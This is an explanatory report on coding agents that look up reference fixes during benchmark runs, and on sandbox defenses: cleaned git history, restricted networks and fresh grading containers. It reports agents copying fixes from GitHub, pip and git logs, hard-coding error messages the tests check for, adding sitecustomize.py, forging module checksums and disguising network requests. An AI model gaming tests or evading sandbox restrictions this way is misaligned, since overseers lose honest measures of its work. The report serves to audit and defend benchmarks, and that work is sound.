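Adams and colleagues at Poolside recorded an agent trying to get code from a package registry. The task came from astropy, a Python library for astronomers. To see the function `_cstack` in "a much older version", the agent tried to download astropy 4.3 with pip, unpack `separable.py` and print 50 lines of it. The shell returned exit code 127, which means it couldn't find one of the commands. The attempt would have failed anyway, because the agent used `unzip` on a `.tar.gz` archive, which `unzip` can't read.

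An old release helps only if the bug appeared after it came out, since otherwise the download contains the same bug. A later release contains the fix. The agent could have got one by leaving out the version number:

```
pip download astropy --no-deps -d /tmp/new
python -m zipfile -e /tmp/new/astropy-*.whl /tmp/new/src
diff astropy/modeling/separable.py /tmp/new/src/astropy/modeling/separable.py
```

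Without a version number, pip fetches the newest release that works with the sandbox's version of Python. The release usually arrives as a wheel, a zip file of what pip would install, including a Python library's readable source code. The last command prints every difference between the buggy file and the newer one. Some differences will be unrelated to the bug, because the newer file also includes any later changes. This makes the fix harder to find than in a single git commit, but an agent that already knows which function to look at has little to sort through.

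The same download can contain the hidden tests. Many projects leave their tests out of the wheel but include them in the source archive, which the registry also offers. Astropy keeps its tests inside the package, so even the wheel has them. Go projects are even more exposed, because Go's public module proxy can serve the source code for any version of a project, normally with the test files. Four of the eleven projects in SWE-Bench Pro are written in Go.

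CAISI found OpenAI's o3 using a package manager on SWE-bench Verified to install the latest version of a library and then reading its source. o3 also tried to make the tests run on the newer copy, for example by adding a file called `sitecustomize.py`. Python runs this file automatically when it starts, so the file can change which copy of a library a program imports. CAISI never saw this succeed, but if it had, the tests would have checked the developers' finished library instead of the agent's repair.

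### Newer code already in the container

An agent can find the answer without network access if the newer code is already on the disk. In the CodeWorld training run, the model copied finished features from `build/lib`.

Even a compiled program can give an agent a clue. One SWE-bench Multilingual task comes from a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line JSON processor. According to Jain, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the container, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem, which pushed it towards searching for the solution. An agent could also run the installed program on any input and see the correct output, which is much of what it would learn from the hidden tests, though it wouldn't see the patch.

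Benchmark builders also leave test files and answers behind by accident. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised edition of the benchmark from Scale AI and Reflection AI. The first round of repairs covered 40 container images, some of which contained leaked test files or fixtures (the data files that tests read). CAISI had a similar accident with Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the answer is a secret string called a flag. Someone had left a flag in a task's configuration file, and agents found it.

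Agents might also find answers in the operating system's package files. In one of Gui's runs, a DeepSeek model working on the Linux kernel looked for kernel source packages cached by Debian, a Linux distribution. It searched the package cache and several system directories and found nothing, but a less carefully built container might have held a newer kernel.

### The project's page and copies of the benchmark

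In one of Cursor's examples, Opus 4.8 was working on a task from Apache Druid, a database, and requested the files in the merged pull request from GitHub's API. It filtered the reply to show only the file names. An agent can learn where to make its changes from the names alone, and the full reply also contains the patch for each file. Jain reports that the agent then reproduced the fix.

When agents can't reach GitHub, they try other sites. At Poolside, they searched web archives, package registries and Bitbucket, another code-hosting site, but not all of these searches worked.

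The benchmark is also on the web. One agent in Cursor's audit found a page that mirrored SWE-bench and showed both the hidden tests and the reference fix. Another agent obtained hidden test files and hard-coded the exact error message that the tests checked for. Unlike copying the reference fix, hard-coding the message may pass the test without fixing the bug.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, a 2026 study of agents that answer questions by searching the web, describes three levels of leakage. At the lowest level, the search results show the benchmark's name or the question's identifier. At the second, the agent finds context that narrows the search, and at the highest, it finds the answer. A coding agent could reach all three levels by searching for a sentence from the issue, recognising a SWE-bench task number in the results and opening the dataset page.

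Tools for building tasks can make the fix easier to find. *Repo2RLEnv*, which turns code repositories into tasks for Harbor, records the base commit and the address of the original pull request in each task's metadata. It can also publish the tasks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. The metadata helps people check where a task came from, but an agent that found the published task would have a direct link to the fix.

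An experiment outside coding gives some evidence of how much such pages can matter. CAISI's *Background* reports that Scale AI had caught models using search tools to look up benchmark answers. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

The problem also occurs in tasks other than bug fixes. *GameLogicBench* (2026) tests agents on the logic of computer games, and some of its tasks come from existing repositories. It ran five agent configurations on those tasks with and without network access. With access, four of the five retrieved the original source, and a manual review of some runs found that the agents had reused it directly.

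### When a lookup is research

Developers read old releases and borrow ideas from published code all the time, so an auditor can't count every download as cheating. One possible test comes from CAISI's definition of solution contamination, which depends on what information would be available in the realistic setting that the task imitates. The developers who fixed the astropy bug could have downloaded version 4.3, which came out before anyone reported the bug, but not a release that contained their own fix. Adams and colleagues list the request for version 4.3 among their agent's hacks. By CAISI's test, that request looks more like research, though the same command without the version number would have counted as looking up the answer.

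That test is less useful when a task doesn't recreate a past event. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, includes one about path tracing, a method of drawing realistic images by simulating light. Poolside's agent searched for similar problems and found smallpt, a small path tracer, on its author's website. Smallpt wasn't a direct solution to the task, but the agent used it as inspiration. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, because recognising that part of a problem resembles a solved one is an important engineering skill. That seems right if the benchmark is meant to measure whether an agent can get a job done with the usual resources, but not if it is meant to measure whether the model can work out a path tracer unaided.

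Another Terminal-Bench task is easier to judge. The agent has to watch a video of someone playing the text adventure *Zork I* as fast as possible and write down the player's moves. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the video's title and the word "commands", and searched speedrun.com for the route. A list of the moves would have given the agent the answer without the video.

### How CAISI counted lookups

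CAISI published its audit in November 2025, using transcripts it had collected earlier for ordinary evaluations. The sandboxes had internet access so that agents could install packages. CAISI ran each model once on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Its figure of at least 0.1% for solution contamination is based on two runs, both by o3, in which the model read newer code and used it to pass. If the five models named in this part of the audit were the only ones tested, the rate was two in 2,490 runs, or 0.08%, which rounds to 0.1%. For o3 alone, the rate was 0.4%.

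CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used language models as reviewers, as described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Each of three models received the full transcript, the task's original score, the reference fix and a rubric. The rubric listed known ways of cheating on the task's benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to leave out, and had an "other" category for anything new. A reviewer could also mark a run as an "unintended solution" if the cheating had led directly to a pass.

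For each detection, the reviewer gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averaged the three confidence scores for each detection and reported those with an average of at least 5. People then checked every successful case.

Most errors in this procedure would make the count too low. The human check removes false positives but can't restore cases that the models missed. Averaging can also discard a real case. Suppose one reviewer gives a run a 10 for certainty and the other two find nothing. If CAISI counts the other two as zeros, the average is 3.3 and the run is dropped. The count also excludes agents that looked up newer code but still failed, or whose lookup made no difference.

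CAISI developed the rubric by starting with reviewers that flagged too much and then reading what they flagged. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives two examples of simple rules for this stage, which were to flag any internet search and to flag any successful solution that differed from the expected one. The second rule is good at finding code that games the tests, but it misses a copied reference fix because the copy matches the expected solution.

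The figure is a lower bound only for CAISI's own runs. CAISI learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that they had run the same benchmark without internet access. Their agents couldn't have used GitHub or pip to find newer code, so their rate for these lookups could be zero.

Agents used the web in the same way on Cybench, whose challenges come from past hacking competitions and often have walkthroughs online. GPT-5 downloaded one walkthrough, searched it for the letters that begin a flag and submitted the result. Hamin and Edelman estimate that agents solved the challenge through such searches in at least 0.3% of Cybench runs. CAISI found three cases with GPT-5, one with o3 and none with the older models it tested.

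### What Cursor counted

In June 2026, Jain published an audit that found far higher rates. He built an agent to review 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, one for each public task, all run at the highest effort setting (Max). The agent judged whether Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known answer in each attempt. It saw the problem statement and the whole trajectory, but not whether the attempt had passed.

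Two of Jain's three main percentages are shares of all attempts, and the third is a share of the successful ones. Opus 4.8 Max scored 87.1% in this setup, so if the audited attempts are the ones behind that score, about 637 of them passed:

| Finding | Out of | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the fix on the public web | All 731 attempts | 57% | 417 |
| Extracted the fix from git history | All 731 attempts | 9% | 66 |
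| Passed after retrieving the fix | About 637 passes | 63% | 401 |

The first two shares add up to 66% only if no attempt belongs to both groups, and Jain doesn't say whether any do. About 55% of all attempts passed after retrieving the fix. The 63% is not a share of all attempts.

Jain then reran the models in a stricter setup. Before each attempt, the harness deleted the git history and created a new repository with a single commit. It also blocked the network, except for a list of package registries. Opus 4.8 Max's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study and one that Cursor had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

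The results for SWE-bench Multilingual cover more models. "Max" and "xhigh" are the effort settings:

| Model | Standard setup | Strict setup | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (Max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.8 (xhigh) | 88.9% | 80.7% | 8.2 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| Opus 4.7 (Max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
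| Opus 4.6 (Max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

The falls change the ranking of the 18 combinations of model and effort that Jain lists. Composer drops from ninth place to last, and Opus 4.6 at Max rises from fifteenth to eighth.

Jain says the GPT models generally had smaller gaps and didn't show the same increase from older to newer versions. But the difference between the two companies' models depends on the effort setting. At "high", two steps below Max, Opus 4.8 lost 3.8 points on Multilingual and GPT-5.4 lost 3.5. At "medium", Opus 4.8 lost 4.0 points and GPT-5.5 lost 1.1. Opus 4.8's losses didn't rise steadily with effort, since it lost more at "low" (5.2 points) than at either of these settings.

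### What the fall in scores measures

All 18 scores on Multilingual fell, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. But the strict setup removed more than the answers. Deleting the git history also removes the commits from before the bug. Some projects' build tools get the version number from git tags and may behave differently without them. Blocking the web removes documentation, discussions of error messages and any dependency that isn't in one of the listed registries.

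Opus 4.6 is a rough control for these effects. If the strict setup had made the tasks much harder for every model, Opus 4.6 should have lost several points too. The newer models may still have lost some legitimate help, since they may read documentation and old commits more than Opus 4.6 does.

The gap could also be too small. The strict setup still let agents download later releases from package registries, so Jain's strict scores may include some copied answers. He calls the network restriction a "best-effort control".

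Faults in the tasks also complicate the comparison. Dan and colleagues found 141 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro whose tests required behaviour, names or files that the instructions never mentioned. In a task from Vuls, a security scanner, the agent had to report the name of a Mac application. The tests required `Sample`, but the instructions led agents to answer `Sample.app`. No configuration solved the task until engineers corrected the instructions, after which all five systems they tested solved it. An agent that finds the reference fix can see what such tests require, so some of the points that models lost in the strict setup may reflect faults in the benchmark rather than an inability to fix the bugs.

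Even with these complications, the scores show that Opus 4.8 didn't need most of the fixes it looked up. About 401 of its passes on SWE-Bench Pro involved retrieval. If all of those passes had depended on retrieval, the strict score would have been about 32%. It was 73.0%, a drop of 14.1 points, which is about 103 tasks, or roughly a quarter of the 401.

Dan and colleagues report a similar result for an unnamed frontier model on the original benchmark. It copied the reference fix word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, about a third fewer. They also cite another team's repair of SWE-Bench Pro, in which closing the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 failures into passes. Chance alone would have produced about as many changes in each direction, so most of the 186 passes probably depended on the leaks.

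### Why the two audits found such different rates

About 55% of the attempts in Cursor's audit passed after retrieving the fix, compared with 0.08% in CAISI's. Some of the difference comes from the definitions, because CAISI counted a run only if the lookup led to the pass, while Cursor's reviewer didn't check whether the model needed the answer. The 14.1-point fall in Opus 4.8's score is closer to what CAISI measured, but it is still about 175 times CAISI's rate.

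Both organisations left the internet open, so network access can't explain the difference. People at CAISI confirmed each successful case, while Jain doesn't describe any human check of his reviewer's verdicts, so some of the 57% may be false alarms. But they can't all be false alarms, since the unnamed model in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* copied fixes on 351 of the original 731 tasks (48%).

The choice of model probably matters most. CAISI tested models from 2025, and only o3 passed by reading newer code. Cursor tested Opus 4.6 and 4.8 in the same two setups, and only 4.8 scored much lower without access to the answers. The benchmark matters too, since Opus 4.8 Max lost 14.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 9.1 on Multilingual. The prompt also matters, though Jain doesn't say how much.

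Newer models don't always look up more answers, however. Dan and colleagues ran Opus 5, a later Claude model, on their 642 revised tasks with the network open. The model contacted code-hosting sites in 32 runs (5.0%) and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. Anthropic may have trained it not to look up answers, or the revised tasks' clearer instructions may have given it less reason to search. It may also have needed less help, since it solved 99.4% of the same tasks with the network closed.

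## Closing the sandbox: clean history, restricted network and separate grading

Opus 5 scored its 99.4% in a sandbox whose maintainers had closed most of the known routes to the fix. They had cleaned the git history, cut off nearly all network access and graded each patch in a container the agent had never touched. *Arctic-SWE* tested what happens without such controls by leaving the history and the network open for 60 attempts. Of the 39 that passed, the agent took the fix from the git log in 17 and downloaded source code from the network in 7.

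### Pruning the later history or replacing all of it

The milder way to clean a repository is to delete everything after the base commit and keep the past. The *Arctic-SWE* team does this in five steps:

1. Detach `HEAD`, git's pointer to the current position, so that it refers directly to the base commit instead of a branch. Deleting the branch then can't leave the checkout without a commit.
2. Delete every ref, including those that git has packed into a single file.
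3. Remove every remote.
4. Expire the whole reflog.
5. Run `git gc --prune=now`.

Step 2 also deletes the tags for old releases, which some build tools need to work out the version number. SWE-bench's own repair keeps those tags by deleting only the ones that point to commits after the base commit.

The more drastic way is to delete the `.git` directory and create a new repository with a single commit. Cursor did this in its strict setup and restored the original history for grading, so that the tests ran as usual. The new repository never contained the future commits, so there are no leftover refs or logs to remove.

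*RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark about removing obsolete code, needs this second method. It takes a project's code at one commit, puts back code that the developers had deleted, and asks the agent to remove it again. The original commit therefore contains the solution, and would reveal it even in a repository with no later history. *RepoClean* also gives all files the same timestamp, since a recent modification time could show which files were changed to create the task.

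An agent in a single-commit repository loses the use of `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line, and `git bisect`, which searches the history for the commit that introduced a bug. *HAFixAgent* (2025), a study of repair agents that use history, found that blame led to an earlier commit for 71.1% of the bugs in one Java collection and 87.4% in one Python collection. These figures don't measure how often that history helps.

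*Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much commit history helps agents repair code. Two agents were given 453 patches that had broken previously passing tests. A tool split each patch into small commits, used `git bisect` to find the one that probably broke the tests, and passed the results to the agent. The share of successful repairs rose from 26.9% to 31.3% for one agent and from 30.8% to 36.0% for the other. Real histories are rarely so tidy, and in a SWE-bench task the agent would have to write a failing test before it could run a bisect. History can also mislead an agent. In one attempt, the agent kept doubting a correct repair because a commit message contradicted it.

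For ordinary bug fixing, the loss is probably small, since Opus 4.6 lost less than one point when Cursor removed the old history and most of the web. But some tasks are impossible without history. *SWE-Time* (2026) requires agents to trace a regression to the commit that caused it, so it keeps the history and original commit identifiers up to a chosen point and removes everything later.

| | Prune after the base commit | Replace with a single commit |
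|---|---|---|
| What the agent keeps | All earlier commits | One snapshot of the files |
| What can go wrong | A forgotten ref or a failed prune leaves the fix behind | Build tools may not find a version number |
| What an honest agent loses | Old release tags, if the builder deletes every ref | Blame, bisect, old commit messages and tags |
| An answer in the older history | Remains | Disappears |

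The last row of the table matters only occasionally. *Code Isn't Memory* (Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents in pruned repositories and then audited 386 transcripts. In five of them, the agent had opened an older commit that changed one of the files in the reference fix. The paper excluded these runs as leaks, which seems strict, because an engineer at the time could have read the same commits. Excluding them changed each result by less than one percentage point.

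### Checking that the fix is gone and the tests still run

In *Arctic-SWE*, an attempt continues even if a clean-up step fails, because stopping for a slow prune would waste the attempt. A failed prune produces no visible error, so the team now checks after the clean-up that the repository has no refs and no remotes. This check revealed that an earlier training run had gone 240 training steps without the clean-up.

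Counting refs catches a clean-up that never ran, but it can miss one that failed at the last step, when the refs are gone and the objects remain. Bhola and colleagues look for the future commits themselves and stop the run before the agent starts if any are left. This stopped 12 of their runs. A maintainer can do a similar check with two counts:

```
git cat-file --batch-all-objects --batch-check | grep -c ' commit '
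git rev-list --count HEAD
```

The first command counts every commit in the object store, and the second counts only the current commit and its ancestors. In the example repository with commits A to D, where B is the base commit, the counts are 4 and 2 before cleaning and 2 and 2 afterwards. If the first count is larger after cleaning, the store still contains commits that cleaning should have removed.

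The maintainer also has to confirm that cleaning hasn't broken the task. Dan and colleagues ran their grader on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, and it passed every reference patch and failed every empty patch. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) set each image's build to fail unless the reference solution gets full marks and a patch that only adds a comment gets zero. For 30 of their 100 tasks, they also wrote patches that cheat, for example by editing the tests, and confirmed that the grader rejects them.

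### Installed copies, caches and dependencies

Even after the repository is cleaned, a package cache elsewhere in the image could contain a later release of the project. When LogicStar shrank the SWE-bench Verified images, it found that each one contained a 136 MB installer for the Python package manager Miniconda and even larger package caches. Nothing needed these files at run time, so LogicStar deleted them to save space. Deleting a cache also removes any later release in it.

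An installed copy of the project itself is harder to remove, because the tests may need to import it. In Python, the usual solution is an editable install (`pip install -e .`), which directs imports to the working files. The agent's changes then take effect immediately, and it has no second copy to read.

The builder of an offline sandbox also has to install the dependencies in advance. The images in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* include the compilers and a filled dependency cache. Such a cache should contain the library versions the project used at the base commit, but no later release of the project itself.

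Vrdoljak and colleagues leave the reference solution and hidden tests in the image, in a directory that only the administrator account can read, and run the agent under an ordinary account. This works as long as the agent can't gain administrator rights. It is safer to keep the files out of the sandbox until the agent has finished, as *Arctic-SWE* does with its test runner.

### A separate network rule for each phase

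Adams and colleagues tried to block GitHub at Poolside and found that other parts of the run needed it. The software that sets up the agent and the software that grades its work both installed dependencies from there. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro V2 solved this by changing the rule during the run:

| Phase | Network in SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Open | The harness installs what it needs before the agent starts |
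| Work | Only the model endpoint | The agent has to send prompts to the model and receive its replies |
| Grading | Open | 32 tasks download dependencies while the tests run |

An open network is less risky during grading because the agent has stopped, but its patch could in principle download the developers' newer version when the tests run it. *Arctic-SWE* reduces this risk on the original SWE-Bench Pro by limiting the grader's network access to a package proxy, a server that passes on requests for libraries.

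On SWE-bench Verified, *Arctic-SWE* keeps the network closed during grading too, which makes nine of the 500 tasks impossible to grade. The tests for these tasks upload files to a public website, for example, or check live links, so even the reference fix times out. *Arctic-SWE* excludes these nine tasks and eight others with different faults. Epoch AI also works offline and excludes 16 tasks. It calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, but expects a far smaller effect because models have solved 11 of the 16 elsewhere.

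The network itself has to enforce the restriction, because an agent can read and unset the environment variables that developers often use to direct programs to a proxy. *Arctic-SWE* enforces its block on direct connections outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change it, and tests the block each time a sandbox starts. The test tries to reach three of the cloud provider's internal addresses, and the run ends at once if any of them answers.

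CAISI found that agents mostly used the internet to install packages, and it now runs coding evaluations fully offline. For cybersecurity tasks, it allows package installation and access to a list of approved sites, because agents also had good reasons to read documentation during those tasks. A package proxy would be a compromise for coding tasks, but it would have to block releases published after the base commit.

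### Why SWE-Bench Pro V2 allows only the model endpoint

Scale AI and Reflection AI released the revised benchmark in October 2026. One frontier model had copied 351 solutions from GitHub, and 114 of them no longer passed once the companies blocked the site. That is 15.6% of the original 731 tasks, close to the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 lost in Cursor's strict setup.

Dan and colleagues let the sandbox contact one named server and nothing else. Opus 5 could then no longer contact code hosts, which it had done in 32 of 642 runs with the network open. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, another team's repair, instead blocks a list of sites. That list has to include every mirror, archive and registry that holds the fix, and Poolside's agents turned to such sites when they couldn't reach GitHub.

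A firewall can't block the web searches that some model companies run on their own servers, because a search can leave the sandbox as an ordinary message to the model. The maintainers therefore also turned off the web tools in Claude Code and Codex, the Anthropic and OpenAI harnesses they used. In one run, Gemini tried to disguise a request for a Go package as traffic to the model endpoint, but the network blocked it.

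### Why the patch needs a fresh container

In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the grader ran in the sandbox the agent had just used. It restored the test files but not the programs that run them. Dan and colleagues showed the problem with a scripted agent that got full marks without changing the source code, by replacing `python3` with a script that printed "PASSED".

Real agents exploited the same weakness when they couldn't download a dependency. Opus 5 and Inkling, another model in the tests, each invented a version of a Go module. In three tasks, Gemini edited the shared module cache or made up entries in module checksum files. These solutions passed in the agent's sandbox, but they depended on files that weren't part of the patch.

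The revised harness saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies the patch to a new copy of the image, and runs the tests there. All of these forgeries then failed. If the grades from the agent's container and the clean one disagree, the harness grades the patch twice more in clean containers and takes the majority of the three clean results.

A fresh container can also protect honest work. A separate comparison of harnesses graded the work in the agent's own container, and 13 attempts failed because the agent had rebuilt a component with one version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript, while the grader used another. A fresh container would probably have prevented these failures. But it doesn't detect fakes inside the patch itself, such as an imitation of a missing library, so the maintainers also search patches for suspicious dependency settings and large new directories.

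### Why the top score also reflects repaired tasks

At 99.4%, Opus 5 failed only four of the 642 tasks. That score isn't comparable with scores on the original benchmark, because the maintainers had repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the tasks that automated audits had flagged. When one of them rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had never seen the original or the fix had to solve the task from the new text.

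Some repairs let the grader pass correct work that it had previously failed. The old grader couldn't apply the hidden tests if the agent had edited the same test data, and 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 failed for this reason. Other repairs added missing information to the task instructions. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions that Dan and colleagues examined, 18 had not been solved by any system tested on the old version. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18.

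Some repairs made tasks harder. The engineers removed leaked solutions from 18 instructions, one of which had specified the block of code to change inside a named function.

Discarding tasks also raises the score. If Opus 5 had failed all 89 discarded tasks, its 638 passes would be 87.3% of the original 731 tasks. That is an extreme case, since the model might have passed some of them.

### Does a closed sandbox still resemble real work?

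Developers search the web and read other projects' code, and Adams and colleagues argue that an agent's ability to do the same is worth measuring. Blocking the web would make the test less realistic. They also think agents will be able to find leaked solutions as long as the network is open, so no benchmark can be fully realistic and also guarantee that agents don't copy.

For tasks built from old public bugs, the case for closing the network is stronger. Each of the 642 tasks in V2 was solved by at least one system whose only network access was to its model, so none of them requires the web. Open access also isn't fully realistic, because developers working on a new bug can't look up its future fix. Jain accepts that some evaluations should include the web and git history, if their purpose is to test how well an agent uses them. Those evaluations would need tasks whose answers aren't online.

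Memorisation is a separate problem. The fixes in SWE-Bench Pro V2 were public before the models tested on it existed, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can't prevent a model from remembering them. Some of the 99.4% may come from memory, but the pass rate doesn't show how much.

### Private code can leak too

A company can avoid much of this by testing agents on its own unpublished code. Jain prefers such benchmarks because agents can keep their normal tools. But the company's repository still contains the answers, as Rajendhran found at Superconductor when one solution looked suspiciously like the original.

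According to its log, the agent searched the company's pull requests, downloaded the main branch, found the right commit and applied it. Superconductor then audited 339 attempts at ten of its own merged changes. In 49 of them (14%), the agent retrieved the original solution, reusing it directly in 32 and relying on it without copying it in the other 17. Grok 4.5 accounted for 20 of the 49, though it made only 30 of the attempts.

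Twelve of the 49 attempts used GitHub's command-line tool, API or search. If the repository was private, these agents must have had credentials for it. A company can prevent this access by keeping GitHub credentials out of the sandbox.

Superconductor's clean-up keeps the history up to the base commit, removes every other ref and all remotes, and prunes the rest of the history. Superconductor also blocks web connections to GitHub but leaves other sites open, which is less of a risk when the code isn't public. Rajendhran doesn't mention blocking SSH, which git can also use to reach GitHub. After the change, the audit found no commits later than the base commit in the agents' logs.

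When Superconductor reran the benchmark, Grok 4.5 at its highest effort setting, running in Cursor, fell from first place to eighth, and Composer 2.5 fell from eighth to sixteenth. With only ten tasks, chance could explain some of this movement, but both models had often retrieved solutions before the clean-up.

Outsiders can't inspect a company's private benchmark. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a report on another set of agent tasks, warns that they also can't rule out that the company chose tasks that favour its own agent. Superconductor's audit is useful to others mainly because the company published what went wrong.

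### Writing new tasks

Writing new tasks avoids bugs that already have a public fix. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote and solved 100 change requests, nearly all for public projects. They could not use a bug that someone had already fixed in public. The solutions are unpublished, and 76 of the tasks remain private.

The maintainers still close the network and hide later commits because some tasks come from open issues, which a project's developers might fix after the benchmark appears. The 24 public tasks could also end up in training data or on a page that an agent can find. Releasing only a minority of the tasks lets outsiders inspect the method without exposing the whole test.

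The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%, far below the top score on SWE-Bench Pro V2. This gap doesn't show how much memory or copying contributed to the older benchmark's scores, because Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that were difficult for current models, and they give partial credit.

New tasks can resist memorisation even when they are based on public projects. *SWE Atlas* (2026) contains 284 expert-written tasks on public projects, which ask agents to answer questions about code, write tests or reorganise existing code. It checked the test-writing and reorganisation tasks for memorised solutions and found no clear evidence of any.

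The main drawback of expert-written tasks is the labour they require. Thirty-nine engineers contributed to *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, and only 17 had tasks in the final set of 100. An automated pipeline can build a task from an old bug for a few cents, and developers train on thousands of these tasks. Replacing old bugs with expert-written tasks is therefore much easier in evaluation than in training, so developers who train on old bugs will still need to clean their sandboxes.

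## What agents do when the answer has been removed

Agents may still look for a fix after it has been removed from their sandbox. In the autumn of 2026, a team at the chip company NVIDIA and, separately, Gui counted how often this happened, and most of the models did it often. The NVIDIA team also found that adding a few sentences to the prompt prevented most of these searches, though this finding relies on language models' judgments of the transcripts.

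### Three models with the network open and closed

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, tested three open-weight models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual and the 113 tasks of DeepSWE. After purging later commits and tags from the containers, they varied whether the agent had network access and whether the prompt told it to build its own solution. The standard prompt neither allowed nor forbade looking up the fix. Each model tried each task three times in each of the four conditions.

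Three language models read every trajectory and voted on whether the agent had tried a shortcut. A shortcut could be fetching the project's newer code, searching for later commits or writing out a fix from memory. The judges also voted on whether the shortcut had helped. They were the same three models as the agents, so each model had one vote in three on its own conduct. The results for SWE-bench Multilingual were:

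| Model | Prompt | Network | Runs with a shortcut attempt | Runs where a shortcut helped | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Standard | Open | 60.7% | 43.8% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Standard | Closed | 58.7% | 25.2% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Own solution | Open | 14.2% | 6.0% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Own solution | Closed | 13.7% | 6.1% | 73.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Standard | Open | 84.7% | 71.2% | 87.7% |
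| GLM-5.3-Flash | Standard | Closed | 83.3% | 23.9% | 75.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Own solution | Open | 9.8% | 4.2% | 75.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Own solution | Closed | 9.4% | 4.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Standard | Open | 90.1% | 79.2% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Standard | Closed | 91.0% | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Own solution | Open | 13.8% | 8.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Own solution | Closed | 13.2% | 8.7% | 79.0% |

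Closing the network hardly changed how often agents tried a shortcut. With the standard prompt, they still tried to reach the project's newer code in 25% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. They also turned to git history and memory more often than with the network open. Searching the local git history never helped on either benchmark, so the clean-up seems to have worked.

Even a single `git log --all` counts as an attempt, and so does downloading the project's current code just to check a finished solution. A 91% rate therefore doesn't mean that Qwen spent most of its time looking for the answer.

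DeepSWE consists of original tasks, so agents should find few published fixes. Agents still looked for them in 55.5% to 89.1% of runs with the standard prompt. With the network open, a shortcut helped in 6.2% to 17.4% of DeepSWE runs, compared with 43.8% to 79.2% of runs on SWE-bench Multilingual.

### What the second prompt changed

Under the second prompt, the agent must write an original solution based only on the current repository. It may not open the project's website, look at commits outside the current branch, search package caches or reproduce code from memory, even "for reference". The prompt also includes a warning that a solution will be discarded if the agent seeks outside help. It's unclear from the experiment whether the agents responded to the clearer rules or to the threat.

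On SWE-bench Multilingual, attempts fell to between 9.4% and 14.2%. With the network open, the new prompt also lowered resolve rates, by 7.2 points for DeepSeek, 12.4 for GLM and 12.7 for Qwen. Closing the network under the standard prompt lowered them by similar amounts (9.4, 12.6 and 12.7 points). With the network closed, the new prompt changed resolve rates by between −0.1 and +2.1 points, which could easily be chance. The new prompt seems to have removed points that came from lookups without making the models worse at fixing bugs.

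On DeepSWE, attempts fell to between 0.9% and 10.3%. Changes in resolve rates ranged from a fall of 5.6 points to a rise of 4.7 points.

The judges may have missed some of the remaining shortcuts. Two of the researchers checked 400 Qwen runs, covering 100 SWE-bench Multilingual tasks in all four conditions. In 87.8% of runs, they agreed with the judges about whether the agent had tried a shortcut, and in 82.3% they agreed about whether a shortcut had helped. But in the 100 runs with the new prompt and an open network, the researchers found 33 where a shortcut had helped, while the judges found only 10.

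The human readers also found far fewer attempts under the new prompt. With the network open, the number of runs with attempts fell from 91 under the standard prompt to 33 under the new one, and with the network closed, it fell from 82 to 14. The sample favoured tasks whose outcomes differed across the four conditions, so these counts aren't estimates for the whole benchmark. The two readers also divided the tasks between them, so we don't know how often they would have agreed.

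### When an agent says that it remembers the fix

With the network closed and the standard prompt in use, the judges still found that shortcuts had helped in 23.9% to 34.0% of runs on SWE-bench Multilingual. In nearly all of these runs, the agent had relied on memory. The judges counted a run if the agent wrote that it recalled the project's later code and then used that code. One example in their instructions is an agent that claims to have seen a particular file from version 0.9.0.

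Such a claim is hard to confirm from a transcript, because a model can be wrong about what it remembers, or remember a fix without saying so. In this condition, the human readers and the judges agreed in only 70 of 100 runs about whether a shortcut had helped. A judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the readers in 76. The judges saw a helpful shortcut in 30 runs. The readers confirmed 12 of these and found another 12 that the judges had missed.

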